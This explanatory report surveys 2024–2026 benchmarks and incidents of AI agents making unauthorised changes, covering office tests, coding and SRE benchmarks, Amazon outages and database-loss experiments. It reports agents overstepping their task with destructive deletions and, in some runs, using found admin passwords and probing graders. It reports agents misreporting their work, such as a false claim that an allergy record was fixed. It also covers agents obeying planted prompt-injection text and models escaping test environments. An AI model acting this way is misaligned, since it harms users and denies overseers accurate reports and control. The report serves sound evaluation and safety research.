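Agents usually complete the tasks in these tests, but they often also change something else. In 2,211 runs of simulated office work, they reached the goal 89% of the time and made a change the user had not authorised 15% of the time. In other tests, the rate of harm ranges from under 1% to over 80% of cases, largely because researchers define harm differently and build different numbers of traps into the tasks.

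### State-based scoring

In state-based scoring, researchers compare the database after a run with the one that a correct run would have produced. A missing change counts as a failure, and so does an extra one. If E is the set of changes that the task requires and W is the set that the agent made, then

missing = E \ W

extra = W \ E

where W \ E means everything in W that is not in E. At the furniture retailer, E contains 312 deletions and W contains 353. Nothing is missing, but there are 41 extra deletions, so the run fails.

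This kind of testing dates from 2024, when Shunyu Yao and colleagues published tau-bench. In it, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline, and the final database has to match an annotated correct version. AppWorld, published soon afterwards by Harsh Trivedi and colleagues, simulated everyday apps. It accepted different routes to the goal and also tested for "collateral damage", meaning changes that the task did not call for.

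A matching final state can hide a harmful step. If the retailer's agent cancels a paid order by mistake and then re-enters it exactly, the database looks right, but the haulage firm has already received the cancellation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) avoids this problem by examining every successful write, meaning every request that changed data, in order. It compares each write with a list of what the user authorised, plus a small allowance for bookkeeping. Reasonable people could disagree about some entries on that list.

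### Success on every try

A single successful run shows that an agent can do a task, but a company needs to know whether it will do so every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k tries at the same task. (The similar-looking pass@k requires only one success in k tries, so it rises with more tries while pass^k falls.) If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

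pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9^8 chance of succeeding eight times in a row, or about 43%.

If each write has a probability q of being wrong, the chance of at least one bad write in n writes is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is 0.1% and n is 1,000, that chance is about 63%.

Pass^8 can be higher than 43% when failures cluster in particular tasks. Suppose a test has ten tasks, and an agent always succeeds at nine of them and always fails at the tenth. Its average and its pass^8 are both 90%, because repeating a task never changes the result. For a given average, differences in success rates between tasks can only raise pass^k above the estimate that assumes independent failures. The 43% estimate still holds for eight tasks picked at random from a large mix, since the eight will often include one that the agent can't do.

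Bad writes can also come in batches, as the retailer's 41 did. If they always came in batches of 41, an average rate of 0.1% would mean only a 2.4% chance of any bad write in 1,000 writes, but a company that had a bad batch would have 41 records to repair.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows this clustering. It tested 18 combinations of harness and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, most of them repairs, with three attempts at each task. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, earned a perfect score in 28 of 36 attempts, or 78%. If each attempt had an independent 78% chance of being perfect, all three attempts would be perfect in about 47% of tasks. But all 28 perfect attempts came from ten tasks, so eight or nine of the 12 tasks (at least 67%) must have had three perfect attempts. The agent never got the other two tasks fully right, so a company using it could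 give those two to a person.

### Office work

For *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a team from Macao Polytechnic University and three other institutions wrote 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task contained one of four traps, and the team ran 11 models once on every task.

| Trap | Request | Unauthorised change | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email (she sent two) | Forwards one of them without asking | 38.8% |
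| Overreach | Reply to a customer about an outage | Also comments on an internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Similar target | Reply to the latest request for a packet | Replies to an older or look-alike email | 7.8% |
| Cascade | Move a meeting to 11 a.m. | Sends new invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

The agents guessed in the ambiguous tasks even though they were instructed to ask a question. They also made more unauthorised changes when the target belonged to a series of meetings, an email thread or a group of linked tickets (22.1%) than when it stood alone (9.4%).

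The paper reports that 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal also included an unauthorised write. That figure is misleadingly high because the ambiguous tasks have no goal to check, so every run of them counts as a success. For the other 156 tasks, it is 4.1%.

Models that completed tasks equally often differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek in 23.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 13.4%. These rates don't measure severity, since an unnecessary internal comment counts the same as an email to the wrong customer. In about half of the runs with an unauthorised change, the change was visible to someone outside the organisation.

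*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026. Eon's product Era generates a fictional company and imitates the software that company uses, including Salesforce, Zendesk and Slack. Each of 19 models attempted each of 41 tasks three times. A program between the agent and the software recorded and blocked every attempted change. It usually returned a message that nothing had changed, but in a few tasks it returned a message that the change had succeeded. The researchers therefore graded what agents tried to do and what they said about it. Code flagged suspicious runs, and a person read each one and made the final decision.

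Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation.

| Violation | Runs |
|---|---|
| False claim about an action or a record | 290 |
| Following misleading text planted in the company's data | 266 |
| Sending sensitive data to the wrong audience | 249 |
| Promise that no record supports | 93 |
| Action that a stated policy forbids | 13 |
| Refusing a proper request | 7 |

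Only the 13 forbidden actions, 0.6% of answered runs, are clearly attempts to make an unintended change. Almost all of them came from one task, in which a user who sounds senior presses the agent to delete records the company must keep. Some of the disclosures would also have changed a record, because the agent tried to post confidential data in a customer's ticket. The planted text is closer to an attack, although parts of it resemble ordinary misinformation, such as Slack messages saying a solved ticket is open again. The 40% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents make unwanted changes.

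Agents can report a change that they failed to make. In one task, the agent had to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic. The system rejected the correction, but in 10 of 57 runs the agent told the clinic that the record was up to date. The database was unchanged, so a search for unwanted changes would have found nothing, and the clinic would have relied on the wrong allergy information.

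Four models had similar violation rates: 22% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 23% for Amazon's Nova Pro, and 24% for Gemini 4 Argon. But GPT-6 Astra did its task correctly in 88 of 123 runs, while Nova Pro did so in only 30 of 122. An agent can have a low violation rate because it attempts little and so has few chances to do damage. The rates also depended on grading decisions. After seeing initial results, the researchers decided how to grade some unclear cases, which raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 22%.

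### Vague requests and risky shortcuts

In office work, ambiguity caused the most trouble. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied it in software operations. Researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Tongji University started with 69 jobs, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a test service. They worded each job in 32 ways, varying how clearly they stated the action and the target and whether they described the system as contained or shared. The system and the correct action stayed the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the wording. The researchers counted a run as harmful if the agent changed the wrong object or used a broader command than the job needed.

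The paper reports tests of five combinations of harness and model, all without confirmation prompts. Its headline range, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%.

Results depended most on how clearly the request named its target. When the request gave the full name, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct, and 9.6% affected a wrong object. When the description fitted several objects, only 8.6% were correct and 75.1% affected a wrong object. An agent could get those vague requests right only by guessing, so the sensible response was to ask.

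Agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38% to 45% of all runs, but the one using DeepSeek-v4 did so in only 1.7%. The harness also made a difference. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex program and in 10.5% in another program, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking.

Agents acted almost as often when the request described a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it described a contained one (65.5%). Adding "this is production" to a vague request is therefore unlikely to make these agents hesitate. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are among their makers' smaller models, so stronger models may respond differently.

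Even a clear request can leave the agent a choice between a safe method and a risky one. In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested such choices with 13 models and 716 tasks, each in an isolated copy of a software project. In 289 tasks, an attacker has planted instructions in the project. The others have no attacker. In 186 of them, a risky shortcut is available, such as resetting a whole database when a small correction would do. In the other 241, the project's own files warn that the requested action would be unsafe.

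On average, the models caused harm in 68.3% of the shortcut runs, where they had only their own judgement to rely on, and in 82.5% of the warning runs, where a file in the project warned them. The rates were 60.2% and 63.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 60.6% and 66.5% for GPT-5.4. The models did worse in the warning runs, though the two groups contain different tasks.

Hu and colleagues' method makes these rates higher than those in the office tests:

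- They leave out runs in which the agent failed or refused unnecessarily. With those runs included, the harmful share for Claude Opus 4.6 across all 716 tasks falls from 54.7% to about 47%.
- They count recommending an unsafe action as well as carrying it out.
- A language model can add a violation that the automatic rules missed, but it can't overturn one that the rules flagged.

Changing the harness had little effect on the average harm rate. On a sample of 100 tasks, the rates with three harnesses were 70.5%, 67.8% and 68.0%.

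### Repairing live systems

In *TheMCPCompany*, Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025) from Brown University and Microsoft gave agents access to Microsoft's Azure cloud through almost 17,000 tools. They mention, in a passage on the risks of using agents, that GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine, which could not be undone. They scored the Azure tasks only on completion, so the paper gives no rate for such mistakes.

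InfraBench, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Iowa State University, includes checks that continue after a repair. Together, the agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, for example through a restart, and 38.9% of those on whether the agent had cleaned up. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, and in one of them nearly every agent failed to remove a marker that showed the incident as still open.

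Besides leaving cleanup unfinished, agents caused new damage in some runs. One task recreates an incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's identity no longer matched the central registry. Some agents corrected the mismatch but made another server unreachable. In a database recovery task, agents in 13 of the 18 combinations spoiled the evidence at least once by opening the database too early. They thought they were only inspecting it, but opening the database can make the program process its log of recent changes and discard data needed for the recovery.

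Gao and colleagues also reviewed 16,511 recorded commands and flagged 27 (0.16%). In 22 of these, the agent was probing the test's grading system. The other five included deleting live copies of data and switching off a security feature on a group of machines. The true number may be higher, because logs survived for only 515 of 648 attempts and there is no full record of the commands cleared in the review. A rate per command also looks smaller than a rate per run, because one run can contain dozens of commands.

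In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology put agents in charge of a running online service for 90 minutes. About 60 faults appeared during the first hour, often several at once, and the test software called the agent every two minutes. Each fault was worth one point, split equally among linking it to the right alerts, finding its cause and repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and none repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before the faults were due to end on their own.

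The researchers measured harm by counting actions on services that the fault could not have affected, and by comparing the total disruption to users with that in a run where no agent acted. Nine of the methods used a language model, and the researchers tested each with two models. Six of those 18 combinations left users worse off than having no agent.

Methods that took fewer actions outside the affected services sometimes caused more disruption. With the model Kimi K2.5, a method called RAG took only 1.5% of its actions outside those services but increased disruption by about 50%, while another method, ReAct, took 21.7% of its actions outside them and reduced disruption by 13%. Counting only out-of-scope actions would have missed this, because an action on the right service can still make things worse. Each figure averages just three runs, so chance could explain part of the difference.

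Agents do much better when they face one incident at a time. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), they resolved up to 78.5% of problems. *SREGym* and Tian and colleagues' test use different faults and scoring, so overlapping incidents may not explain the whole gap. Tian and colleagues also tested ReAct with fewer faults. It fully handled 16.7% of faults in runs with five, 6.7% in runs with ten and none in runs with about 60, but other settings also changed between these runs.

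### Do newer models do better?

Comparing models across tests would be misleading because the tests count different things. Within a single test, the later model in a family usually does better.

| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in Era's simulated company | Claude Opus 5: 37% | Claude Opus 5.5: 22% |
| Violations in Era's simulated company | GPT-6 Sol: 41% | GPT-6.1 Sol: 29% |
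| Violations in Era's simulated company | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 48% | Claude Sonnet 5: 51% |
| Violations in Era's simulated company | Claude Sonnet 5: 51% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 42% |
| Harmful runs in SABER | GLM-4.7: 77.0% | GLM-5: 71.0% |
| Harmful runs in SABER | DeepSeek-V3: 72.4% | DeepSeek-V3.2: 79.6% |
| Perfect attempts in InfraBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 36% | Claude Sonnet 5: 64% |
| Perfect attempts in InfraBench | Claude Opus 4.8: 64% | Claude Opus 5: 72% |

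The differences between the Sonnet models in Era's company are small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek's decline may be partly because the newer version is more capable. The older version failed or refused unnecessarily in 26% of SABER's tasks and the newer one in 14%, so the newer one more often got far enough to do harm. GPT-5.6 Sol had a violation rate of 51% in Era's company, but Sadon and colleagues ran it with its reasoning switched off, so it can't be fairly compared with the GPT-6 models.

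Developers' own tests come closer to measuring unwanted actions. In one test, OpenAI counted unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 89% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's and about 75% lower than Claude Fable 5.1's. These relative figures don't show how often any of the models caused harm, because an 89% fall could take a rate from 10% to 1.1% or from 1% to 0.11%.

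There is less independent evidence about the newest models. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* and SABER all checked actual changes, but used models that their makers have since replaced. Li's timeout tests included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but covered only duplicates and similar faults.

### Tests with traps and ordinary work

Every task in *Task Success Is Not Enough* contains a trap, as do the action tasks in *World of Workflows*. Ordinary work contains fewer. If a share h of requests contains a trap, and an agent makes an unwanted change in a fraction f of those and a fraction g of the rest, its overall rate is

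h × f + (1 − h) × g

These tests estimate f, but few of them measure g and none measure h. Li's agents created no duplicates in runs without a fault, so g was close to zero for that one kind of mistake.

Test conditions can also raise or lower f. Ji and colleagues switched off confirmation prompts, which many companies would keep. On the other hand, a test system is small and starts fresh for every run, while a real customer database may contain thousands of similar names and years of old mistakes, some possibly made by an earlier agent.

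A company can estimate h from its own records. Suppose the furniture retailer reads 500 past requests to its agent and finds ten that could refer to more than one order, so h is 2% for ambiguity. In the office tests, GPT-5.4 guessed in 26.7% of ambiguous tasks and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 60%. If the retailer's ambiguous requests are about as hard as those tasks, it can expect about five unauthorised changes per 1,000 requests with GPT-5.4 and 12 with Qwen, not counting other kinds of mistakes.

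## What decides the size of the damage?

The size of the damage depends on what an agent tries to do, what its permissions allow, and how much of the result the system can undo. People arguing over an incident tend to blame one of these, as Amazon and the Financial Times did after an outage in December 2025, and both may have been right. An experiment published in November 2026 varied all three. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database. Restricting the agent's permissions prevented some kinds of loss completely and others hardly at all. Backups reversed every data loss in the tests that included them.

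### Model, permissions or system?

The argument that the model's judgement decides the size of the damage is that an agent needs some power to be useful. The furniture retailer's agent had to be able to delete orders because that was its job. Unless somebody had already marked the dummy orders as tests, permissions could not have let the agent delete them while protecting gift-card orders with the same total, so the damage depended on which orders the agent chose. Models with identical tools also behave differently. In the office tests, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal equally often, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes three times as often.

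People who put permissions first reply that a better model makes a mistake rarer, while a missing permission stops it every time. If the token the PocketOS agent found had worked only for web domains, the agent's wrong guess about staging would have produced an error message. An engineer can also list in advance everything a login can delete, which nobody can do for the decisions a model might make. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several US banks are now taking this approach, limiting the systems and credentials their own agents can use after OpenAI models escaped their test environments.

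Both arguments concern what happens before the damage, but sooner or later a person or an agent with enough permission will make a mistake. The size of the damage then depends on the system. However poor the agent's judgement at PocketOS, Crane could have cancelled the deletion if Railway's 48-hour delay had also covered requests from programs.

The three factors multiply. Summing over every harmful action *a* that an agent might attempt,

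expected damage = Σ p(a) × g(a) × L(a)

where p(a) is how often the agent attempts the action, g(a) is 1 if its permissions allow the action and 0 if they don't, and L(a) is the loss that remains after everybody has undone what they can. An action does no damage if any one factor is zero. Asking what share of a particular loss came from the model and what share from the permissions therefore has no clear answer, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. The factors can also influence each other, since an agent that can't take one action may try another.

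### The Cost Explorer outage

GeekWire summarises a Financial Times account, based on four people familiar with the matter, of the December 2025 outage of Cost Explorer, Amazon's cost-tracking service. Engineers had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention.

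Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that a person or program assumes for a task. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

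The employees described why the agent attempted the deletion (p in the formula), while Amazon described why the attempt succeeded (g). Kiro's plan would have ended in an error if its role had been narrower. If the plan had been more cautious, the role would still have been too broad, and perhaps nobody would have noticed.

Amazon's comparison with manual changes is weaker evidence than the company suggests. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but might have been much less likely to try it while repairing a live service. Settling this would require figures on how often Amazon's engineers and agents choose such a deletion when they have the same access, and Amazon has published none. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation based on permissions. The anonymous employees' account is also incomplete, because somebody gave the agent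 that access and let it work without approval.

Neither side explains why the interruption lasted 13 hours or discusses L, which partly determined its length. If Amazon could have restored the environment in five minutes, the same decision under the same role would hardly have made the news.

The two sides also disagreed about whether a second outage had affected Amazon's cloud business. Amazon called this claim "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

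Afterwards, Amazon required peer review for access to production. This fits either diagnosis, since a colleague might notice that a role is too broad or question a plan to delete everything. It is unclear from Amazon's wording whether the colleague reviews only the access or also each change made with it.

### The retail outages of March 2026

A similar dispute followed in March over Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents on the site in a single week. Amazon says that the incidents it reviewed were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that AI-written code caused none of them.

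In the one incident that did involve AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Because the engineer made the change, this was not an unintended change by an agent. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian would call the tool's part an informational failure, which did damage only once the engineer acted on it.

Amazon nevertheless says the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems let the engineer's mistake have a broader impact than it should have. That explains why the outage was large, but not why the engineer made the mistake. A correct wiki page would have prevented this error, and better limits on how far a change can spread would have contained it and many others. Amazon could reasonably consider those limits the more valuable fix, but the bad advice was still one of the causes.

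The company's internal papers first described the week differently. Fortune (2026) reports that a document for the weekly operations meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. They may have deleted it because it was wrong or because the company disliked how it would look. The published accounts don't include the evidence behind either version.

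Accounts of Amazon's response also differ. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies adding new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools and says it only updated its internal guidance.

### The same mistakes in different databases

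Nobody can rerun a real incident with a different model or a narrower role, so Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, made these comparisons in a simulated shop. They registered their predictions and methods in October, before the main tests. All three work on LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and their team also sells a commercial product. They disclosed that their tool's design would benefit if the tests showed that a database's own permissions work better than a filter placed in front of it.

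The first part of the study used a script, not AI, to make 22 kinds of mistake, including removing a table, deleting many rows, and running a staging clean-up on production. The script made these mistakes on four conventional databases (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite) with different permissions, both with and without a backup.

Of the 21 mistakes that could be compared, 20 had the same result on every database where they applied. The exception was removing a table inside a transaction, a group of statements that a program can cancel before they become final. When the script cancelled the transaction, PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB make such a removal final immediately, so the table was lost.

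Without a backup, between 15 and 18 of the mistakes permanently destroyed protected records, depending on the database. None did when the database had the minimum backup described in its maker's documentation. This was an easy test, because nobody had changed the shop's data between the backup and the mistake. In a working business, the kind of backup determines how much of the work done since the last backup survives. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator's account created by one of the mistakes remained after the restore, because the backup covered only the shop's data.

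The script also compared a restricted login with a filter that blocks destructive-looking statements. The table shows, for five of the nine kinds of mistake, how many of the otherwise damaging cases each one prevented.

| Mistake | Cases | Restricted login | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a table or other object | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 25% | 50% |
| Changing many rows | 6 | 0% | 100% |
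| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 100% | 67% |
| Running a staging clean-up on production | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The restricted login could not remove tables or change their structure, but it could still edit and delete rows because ordinary shop software needs to do both. The filter's perfect score for mass changes means little, because the researchers wrote its rules and the test mistakes in the same week. Neither method stopped the clean-up meant for staging from running on production, because every statement in it was ordinary and permitted.

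### What live agents destroyed

In the second part, Kaya and colleagues let agents make their own mistakes in nine data systems. Some tasks were harmless, such as marking an order as shipped, but others made a damaging mistake easy. In one, the user says the disk is 95% full and asks the agent to free some space. In another, the agent is told to clean up production by removing everything except five named tables, but the list leaves out a backup copy of the orders.

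Four small open models each attempted 12 core tasks in three wordings, three times per wording, for a total of 432 trials for each system and level of access. Every fiftieth record was protected. A loss counted as permanent if the agent destroyed or wrongly altered a protected record and the system's built-in undo features could not restore it. These trials had no separate backup. "Full access" means the login that each system's quick-start guide provides, usually an administrator's.

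| System | Any loss, full access | Any loss, restricted | Original records lost, full access | Original records lost, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| Kafka | 49 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| MySQL | 66 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| SQLite | 67 | No logins | 27 | No logins |
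| Valkey | 57 | 1 | 48 | 0 |

The last two columns leave out trials in which only the backup copy of the orders disappeared. Those made up 215 of the 392 trials with a loss under full access. In 154 of the 215, the agent was following the instruction to remove everything not on the list. The researchers still counted these trials as losses because a business may depend on the backup copy.

Agents working in Cassandra were no more careful than the others. With full access, they destroyed protected records in 62 trials, but Cassandra saves a snapshot before it empties or removes a table, and the snapshots restored the records in all 62. ClickHouse keeps a removed table for eight minutes, which reduced the number of trials with lost records from 68 to 17. The researchers attempted recovery seconds after each mistake, so a company that noticed a missing ClickHouse table after the eight minutes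 had passed would have recovered less. They also added this recovery test after seeing their first results.

Two other rows depend on how the researchers set up the test. In Valkey, which keeps data in memory, they put production in the database that every connection opens first. Agents that tried to empty staging without first switching databases emptied production instead, which caused 23 of the 57 losses. Another 15 came from a command that empties every database, so a different layout would not have prevented them. MySQL normally keeps a log of changes that can help rebuild lost data, but the researchers loaded the shop's data with the log switched off and cleared the log before each trial.

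Loss rates varied about as much between models as between systems. With full access, they ranged from 3.0% for Granite 4.1 8B to 16.8% for Gemma 4 12B, and from zero on Cassandra to 15.5% on SQLite. Kaya and colleagues estimated the spread between systems at 1.13 times the spread between models, but the margin of error is wide enough that either could be larger. They warn against treating the results as a ranking of models.

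Less skilled agents were not reliably safer. The models completed only 8% to 26% of the ordinary tasks on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, often because they used the wrong language for the system. They still destroyed protected records in 19% of the risky tasks on Valkey, close to the 20% on PostgreSQL, where they were far more competent. A one-word command can empty a Valkey database, so an agent that can't find one customer's record can still delete all of them. On OpenSearch, a search system, lack of skill seemed to offer some protection. The two models that could use it well lost data in 27% of the risky tasks, compared with 6% for the other two.

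### What restricted access prevented

Restricted access reduced losses on six of the eight systems that have logins, but the benefit was much less even in the columns for original records. Valkey's losses fell from 48 trials to none because nearly all of them came from commands that emptied whole databases, which the restricted login could not use. On Kafka, which passes streams of messages between programs, the restricted login could not delete records, and the losses also disappeared.

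Original records were lost on PostgreSQL in 21 trials with either login. The restricted login could not remove or empty a table in one step, but it could delete rows, which caused most of the damage. In the disk-space task, agents sometimes tried to empty a table in one step, failed, and then pursued the same aim by deleting its rows. They did this in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

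Some of these losses came from an attack in one task, where a planted instruction in a customer-support note told AI assistants to delete cancelled orders. Without that task, losses under full access fall from 21 to 10 on PostgreSQL and from 31 to 21 on MySQL. The table therefore overstates how much original data agents destroyed through ordinary mistakes, especially on the systems where restricting access appeared to have the least effect.

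Restricting access had little effect on success in the ordinary tasks. The largest drop was nine percentage points, on Cassandra, and it could be due to chance. On three systems, the agents completed hardly any tasks even with full access, so a drop would not have shown up there.

The agents' reports did not reliably show what needed restoring. In at least a fifth of the trials with damage, the agent gave no useful description of what it had changed, usually because it reached its turn limit before writing a report. Repairs could take longer in these cases because someone must first compare the data with an earlier copy.

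### The predictions that failed

Kaya and colleagues made seven predictions, and only three passed the tests they had set. Two of the three passed largely because of how the study was designed. Backups reversed the scripted losses, which mainly confirms that the makers' instructions are correct. The restricted login prevented more changes to a table's structure than the filter did, but only because the researchers defined it as one that cannot make them.

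The third prediction was that attempts at damage would vary more between systems than between models. At first, the variation between systems seemed about four times as large as the variation between models. But the count treated every deletion or update as an attempt at damage, even those the user had requested. On the four risky tasks that asked for no deletion, reset or update, the ratio fell to about one. It fell to 0.44 on the five systems that all the models could operate, meaning that attempts there varied more between models. Part of the original difference probably came from agents failing to use certain systems at all.

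The most relevant of the four failed predictions was that the same scripted mistake would often cause different permanent losses on different databases. The researchers had required a difference for at least 30% of mistakes and found one for 5%. This part of the study covered only four databases, none of which can restore a removed table by default. It excluded Cassandra and ClickHouse, where the live trials did show a difference.

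They had also predicted that agents would misreport or omit their damage in clearly more than a quarter of cases, but the rate was 23%. Another prediction, that agents would obey the planted instruction equally often on every system, failed mainly because some agents never managed to read the instruction. One task was designed to test whether agents would use an administrator's password if they found it. No agent found the password in that task, although a few found and used one in other tasks.

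The largest doubt is whether the results apply to the models companies use, which are mostly much stronger than those tested. The tested models had between 4 and 35 billion parameters, and all ran on one laptop in a compressed form. Loss rates were similar for a 4-billion-parameter model and a 35-billion-parameter one (12.0% and 12.7%), but that comparison used a single run of each task and is no basis for predicting how GPT-6 Astra would behave. The tests also contained only 12 core tasks, and repeated attempts at the same task usually ended the same way, so the 432 trials on each system provide much less evidence than 432 separate tasks would.

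The results about permissions and undo features should carry over better to other models, because they depend on the software. Cassandra saves its snapshot whichever model sends the command. But a stronger model might cause most of its losses in a different way, and a restricted login helps only if it blocks the commands that model uses. The study also doesn't cover cloud controls, such as the role behind the Cost Explorer outage, or commands that delete a server along with its database.

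### Hurried patches in November 2026

AI can also increase damage without making any change itself. In mid-November 2026, several outages hit American banks, air traffic, Microsoft, Apple and the National Security Agency. Some officials and bank executives linked them to security patches that people had installed hastily to fix flaws that AI had found.

*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report by The Washington Sun. Three unnamed sources told the newspaper that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately blamed the outages on rushed fixes when speaking to members of Congress. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team gave a similar account of the NSA and bank outages in *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). Warner's own statement was more cautious. He called his assessment preliminary and did not identify any affected system,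 according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*.

The organisations' public explanations are more varied. IANS reports the explanations given by the NSA and the Federal Aviation Administration, and RadarOnline's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Defends Bank Resilience After Outages* (2026) reports those given by Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase.

| Outage | Public explanation |
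|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Software from an update four months earlier interacted with a new update and a shift in network traffic |
| US flights | Excessive data flooded the air traffic network, and a contractor had been installing a router at one of two suspected sites |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affected hardware on the bank's own premises |
| NSA internal systems | Service deteriorated during scheduled routine maintenance |

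None of these explanations includes a flaw found by AI, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, expressly ruled out AI as a cause. A bad patch could still fit the accounts from JPMorgan and the NSA, since a patch can introduce a bug and routine maintenance often includes patching. The flight stoppage looks least like a patching failure. BNN Bloomberg's *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that nothing so far indicated that the outages were related. Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026) adds that the head of the main US bank regulator called the JPMorgan outage "an isolated incident", although the regulator planned to examine it further.

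There is much better evidence that patching has increased than that it contributed to any particular outage. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as in the previous November. Forlini reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff. Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security told Reuters that emergency patches now reach core systems within hours, often without full testing.

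More changes mean more failures, even if each change is as safe as before. Suppose, for illustration, that every fix has an independent 0.1% chance of breaking something. The chance of at least one breakage in a month is then about 6% with 60 fixes and about 70% with 1,200. Fixes usually arrive in bundles, so the real increase is probably smaller, but hurried testing would raise it again.

Delaying a patch also carries a risk, because attackers can use AI to find the same flaws. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck said that about 100,000 flaws had become public in 2026 and that attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them. A company usually can't be sure in advance which flaws attackers will use, so a cautious security team may rush many fixes that could have waited for proper testing.

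People approving these patches can also miss side effects. Amit Shah, head of the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the approver sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying faults in their software. That will happen only if they add new flaws more slowly than they remove old ones.

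## Which safeguards prevent a change or undo it?

No single safeguard prevents or reverses all six kinds of unintended change. Narrow permissions stop an agent from taking actions its job doesn't require, and delays and backups can reverse a deletion, but nothing can recall an email or a settled payment. In tests, checks outside the model stopped most risky actions without slowing the work much. None of those tests measured how often employees catch bad changes when reviewing them for approval, although most agent products rely on that approval.

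### One deletion and six layers

Suppose Maria Keller has signed up twice at the furniture retailer, and an employee asks the agent to delete her spare account. The agent instead deletes the account she uses, which contains 23 records, including a paid order for a £640 table. When a paid order disappears, a business rule refunds the payment and emails the customer, so choosing the wrong target also causes two hidden side effects.

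| Layer | Can stop, reverse or reveal | Usually misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Unauthorised action, some excessive scope | Wrong target, wrong amount, duplicate, hidden side effect | Writing and updating the rules |
| Preview of effects | Excessive scope, wrong amount, some wrong targets and side effects | Duplicate, unauthorised action if nobody reads the preview | A copy of the system to try the change on |
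| Human approval | Wrong target, excessive scope, wrong amount, unauthorised action | Duplicate, hidden side effect | Employees' time and attention |
| Delayed deletion | Deletions with a wrong target, excessive scope or no authority | Wrong amount, duplicate, side effects that start at once | Storage, and data that lingers |
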